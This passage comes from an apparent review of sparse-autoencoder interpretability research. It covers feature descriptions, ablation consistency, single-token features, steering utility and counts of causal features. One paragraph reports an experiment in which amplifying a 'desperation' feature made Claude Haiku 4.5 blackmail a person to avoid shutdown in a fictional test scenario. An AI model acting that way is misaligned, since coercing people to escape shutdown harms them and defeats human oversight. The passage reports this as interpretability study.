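The researchers chose groups of similar-looking features, which partly explains the poor results for activating text and promoted tokens. These descriptions might do much better on a random set of features. With only 10 groups, one or two easy cases could account for much of the improvement, and repeating the ranking in different orders doesn't add new cases.

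In one example, three features are active on a question about the color of a sapphire. All three appear related to blue, based on the tokens they promote. The later features suggest that one is about naming blue, another is about red, green and blue as the three components of a color code, and the third is about color in general. Inhibiting the feature for naming blue changed the answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting either of the others did not change it.

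They found a similar difference among features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was given a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. It normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person, but amplifying the others did not. The features' connections suggested that this one was related to acting on desperation and the others to discussing it. Features that respond to the same subject can therefore differ in whether they make the model write about it or act on it.

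### Removing one feature in many contexts

*Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis* (FEGA), the method that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces, measures how consistent a single feature's effect is. It removes the feature in many contexts where it is active and compares the changes in the logits. If $\mathbf{u}^{(c)}$ is the function that the rest of the model applies in context $c$ to turn an internal vector into logits, the effect of removing feature $i$ is

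$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^{(c)} = \mathbf{u}^{(c)}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)} - f_i^{(c)}\mathbf{d}_i\big) - \mathbf{u}^{(c)}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}\big)$$

Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction, so they differ only in the feature. The basic measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between the effects in different contexts:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\cos\big(\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^{(a)}, \boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^{(b)}\big)$$

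For the DNA feature, A/1/2937, this average would be close to 1, because removing the feature always changes the logits roughly in proportion to its logit weights. In a deeper model, the later layers can respond differently in each context.

The experiments used three types of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the model, and compared two groups of features. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. The researchers looked for features whose activations could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris to make the model answer "Japan" instead of "France". Pointer-like features support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. These had to be active in at least 90% of a task's examples, regardless of the specific words.

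If all of a feature's effects pointed in nearly the same direction, FEGA labeled it a directed ray. Otherwise, it checked for other patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions:

| Features | Number tested | Directed ray | A few dimensions | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |
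| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |

The few remaining features had either effects in opposite directions along one line or several distinct groups of effects. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, about 0.2%, were directed rays. Three pointer-like features, about 1%, were directed rays, but three is too few for a comparison, and a feature selected in several tasks counts more than once.

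It makes sense that a pointer-like feature's effects vary with context. A feature that helps the model copy any word should raise the probability of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and of "car" when it is "car", so averaging its effects would hide what it does. Value-like features have a more definite subject, but removing one for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and change the probability of words about language in another.

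These features can still have a consistent effect on the tokens that matter, even though directed rays are scarce. The cosine similarity covers all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, most of them irrelevant to a given prompt. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logit of "France" by 3 in every context and also changes every token's logit by about 0.02, in a pattern unrelated from one context to the next. The average cosine similarity would be only about 0.08, even though removing the feature reliably divides the odds of "France" by about 20. Irrelevant tokens also made the logit weights of the two Arabic features in transformers A and B look less similar than their effects were.

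FEGA also ignores the size of the effects when it compares directions. The search for value-like features in the ReLU SAE selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features, many of which may have contributed little individually. Some of the unclear cases may be features that hardly affect the output, even though features with fewer than eight measurable effects were excluded. The results come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

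A feature's effect can also depend on the strength of the intervention and on whether other features are changed at the same time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes features that are most active on an AI model's disclaimers about itself. At some strengths, steering with them produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. The paper also describes three nearly perpendicular features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to do unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength made it write placeholder text.

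*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to use properties of the SAE to predict how stable a feature's effects will be across contexts and how far they will spread. It covers 300 features in each of two models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The study does not pair every model with every type of SAE, so it can't isolate how much the SAE matters.

### Features for a single word

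The simplest feature to compare across SAEs is one that is active on a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAEs. For their ablations, they selected features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. They removed each feature wherever it was active in ordinary web text and measured the average change in the logit of the matching token. For comparison, they removed other features of the same SAE with similar average activations.

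Removing the single-token features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. These layers come from seven combinations of model and SAE family that cover a model's full depth or nearly so. The result is therefore fairly general, but the effects are often small. The averages for the Gemma models were:

| Model | SAE family | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
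|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |

A change of −0.262 lowers a token's odds by about 23%, and a change of −0.006 lowers them by less than 1%. Liu and Deng found much larger changes, but only for features with a clear reading at their strongest activation. Cho and colleagues averaged over all positions where a feature was active, which gives a better idea of its usual effect.

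As with Liu and Deng's early features, the measurement mostly concerns immediate repetition of the same token. This matters more for numbers, which often follow one another, than for most nouns, which rarely repeat. Features for numbers had the largest average effect, −0.522, compared with −0.063 for ordinary nouns. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because features for function words such as "the" came second, at −0.220.

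Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output, so the selection favors features that directly affect its logits. To account for this, the researchers compared the features with others about as well aligned with an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. The effect was also significant in 31 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output embeddings.

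Removing a feature in an early layer had a small effect on the final logit but disturbed the logit lens predictions for later layers. In the Gemma models, this disturbance was 4 to 16 times as large for early layers as for late ones. An early feature can therefore matter to the computation even if removing it barely changes the next token, which fits the low output scores of early features.

The effects also depended on the SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, removing single-token features had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, while GemmaScope's SAEs use a learned threshold for each feature. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token in the same model, the BatchTopK features tended to have larger effects.

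The activation rule doesn't seem to explain this. In a comparison of 142 pairs with the same model, layer and SAE width, features from an SAE with thresholds had larger effects than those from a TopK SAE, but the difference was only marginally significant. Other parts of the training, such as the data, could be responsible. A word doesn't have a single feature with a fixed effect, because two SAEs can divide the model's representation of the word differently. Removing one feature can therefore leave more of that representation in place with one SAE than with the other.

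The largest reported difference, between LlamaScope and Gemma SAEs, is harder to interpret. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues checked its token's rank in the logit lens at the same layer. The rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62% to 71% for most of the Gemma SAEs. They take this as a sign that other LlamaScope features carry the same information as the removed one.

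The paper presents the contrast as one between SAE families on the same model, but its full-depth LlamaScope results come from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, not from Gemma. Llama's separate input and output embeddings offer another explanation. The features were selected for their similarity to the token's input embedding, so they may have little influence on the token's logit-lens rank. The rank could then stay almost the same even if no other feature represented the word.

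### Interpretable SAEs and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with features that are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models. They measured interpretability with an automated test of the feature descriptions, similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, and steering with the AxBench score on 100 concepts per SAE.

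They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). The more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship depended on sparsity. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 among those with about 160, and slightly negative among those with about 520, although each figure comes from only 15 SAEs. When an SAE has many active features, each may be readable yet account for little of the model's behavior, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

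The correlation of 0.298 is between average scores for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether features with better descriptions steer better within one SAE. Even if the correlation between SAEs were perfect, a feature with a clear description could have no useful effect.

Wang and colleagues then tried to select better features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changed. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens the feature is supposed to promote. It improved the average steering score in every model:

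| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over selection by output score, but these averages imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Averaging the percentage gains for individual SAEs could give a higher figure. The procedure also kept the best of several feature groups for each SAE, so part of the improvement may come from choosing the group after seeing its steering results.

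The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from feature selection was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability matters even less for the features that steer best. However, a larger percentage gain doesn't necessarily mean a higher final score. If one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and another from 0.20 to 0.35, the first has the larger percentage gain but the second still steers better. More interpretable SAEs could therefore have the best selected features even without a larger percentage gain.

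### Do wider SAEs contain more features that matter?

A wider SAE has more features, but they need not all affect the output. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, argue that the number with a substantial effect approaches a limit set by the model. They compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features. For each feature, they estimated the average effect of its activation on the output from a gradient:

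$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|f_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\right|\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after an intervention. A feature counted as causal if its score was above a threshold, set so that exactly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE passed.

The number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew from 15,973 in the smallest SAE to 249,566 in the largest, a factor of 15.6. The number of causal features grew only from 328 to 1,427, a factor of 4.35. At least by this measure, most of the additional features had little effect on the output.

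It is less certain that the number of causal features levels off. The counts at the seven widths were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427, so the last doubling in width nearly doubled the count. The limit of about 1,990 comes from fitting a curve to the last four counts and has a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. In these data, causal features increase more slowly than active ones, but there is no clear plateau yet.

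The theoretical argument concerns the number of directions in the residual stream that affect the logits, which can't exceed the stream's 2,304 dimensions. To connect this with a count of features, Sarkar and Deka make three assumptions:

- As the SAE gets wider, its decoder directions eventually cover every direction that affects the output.
- The gradient-based scores rank features correctly by their causal influence.
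- Every feature fires at least some of the time.

These assumptions allow several features to share a direction or lie between the directions of others, so the number of features can exceed the number of dimensions. It did in another series of SAEs, where the count reached 28,801 and the wider SAEs also had more active features per token. The researchers consider that series misleading because of this difference in sparsity, but it shows that counting features is not the same as counting directions.

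The evidence that the scores rank features correctly is also mixed. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the results of exact activation patching, but at only 0.36 with the results of setting features to zero, the kind of ablation used for the Arabic feature. Templeton and colleagues had found much closer agreement between attribution and ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Lowering the threshold to a tenth of its original value multiplied the number of causal features by 21, a larger increase than in the number of active features. The researchers had decided in advance that growth should stay below a factor of 10 at four of five thresholds, but it did so at only three. They attribute this failure to noise at low thresholds. An appendix gives growth factors of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12 that the main text gives at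 0.3 times the original.

A rare feature can fall below the threshold even if it has a strong effect whenever it is active, because the score is an average over all the text. Suppose one feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and a wider SAE replaces it with ten features that are each active on 0.01% and have the same effect when active. Each new feature has a tenth of the original score, so all ten may fall below the threshold even though the wider SAE accounts for the same behavior. The DNA feature could easily be missed this way, since the experiment used only 200 passages of general text.

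Sarkar and Deka found direct evidence of this dependence on the text in a smaller model, Pythia 70M. Other researchers had identified 56 features that help the model make verbs agree with their subjects. On sentences designed to test agreement, 55 of these features were among the top 5% by score. On general text, the method recovered only 4% of them.
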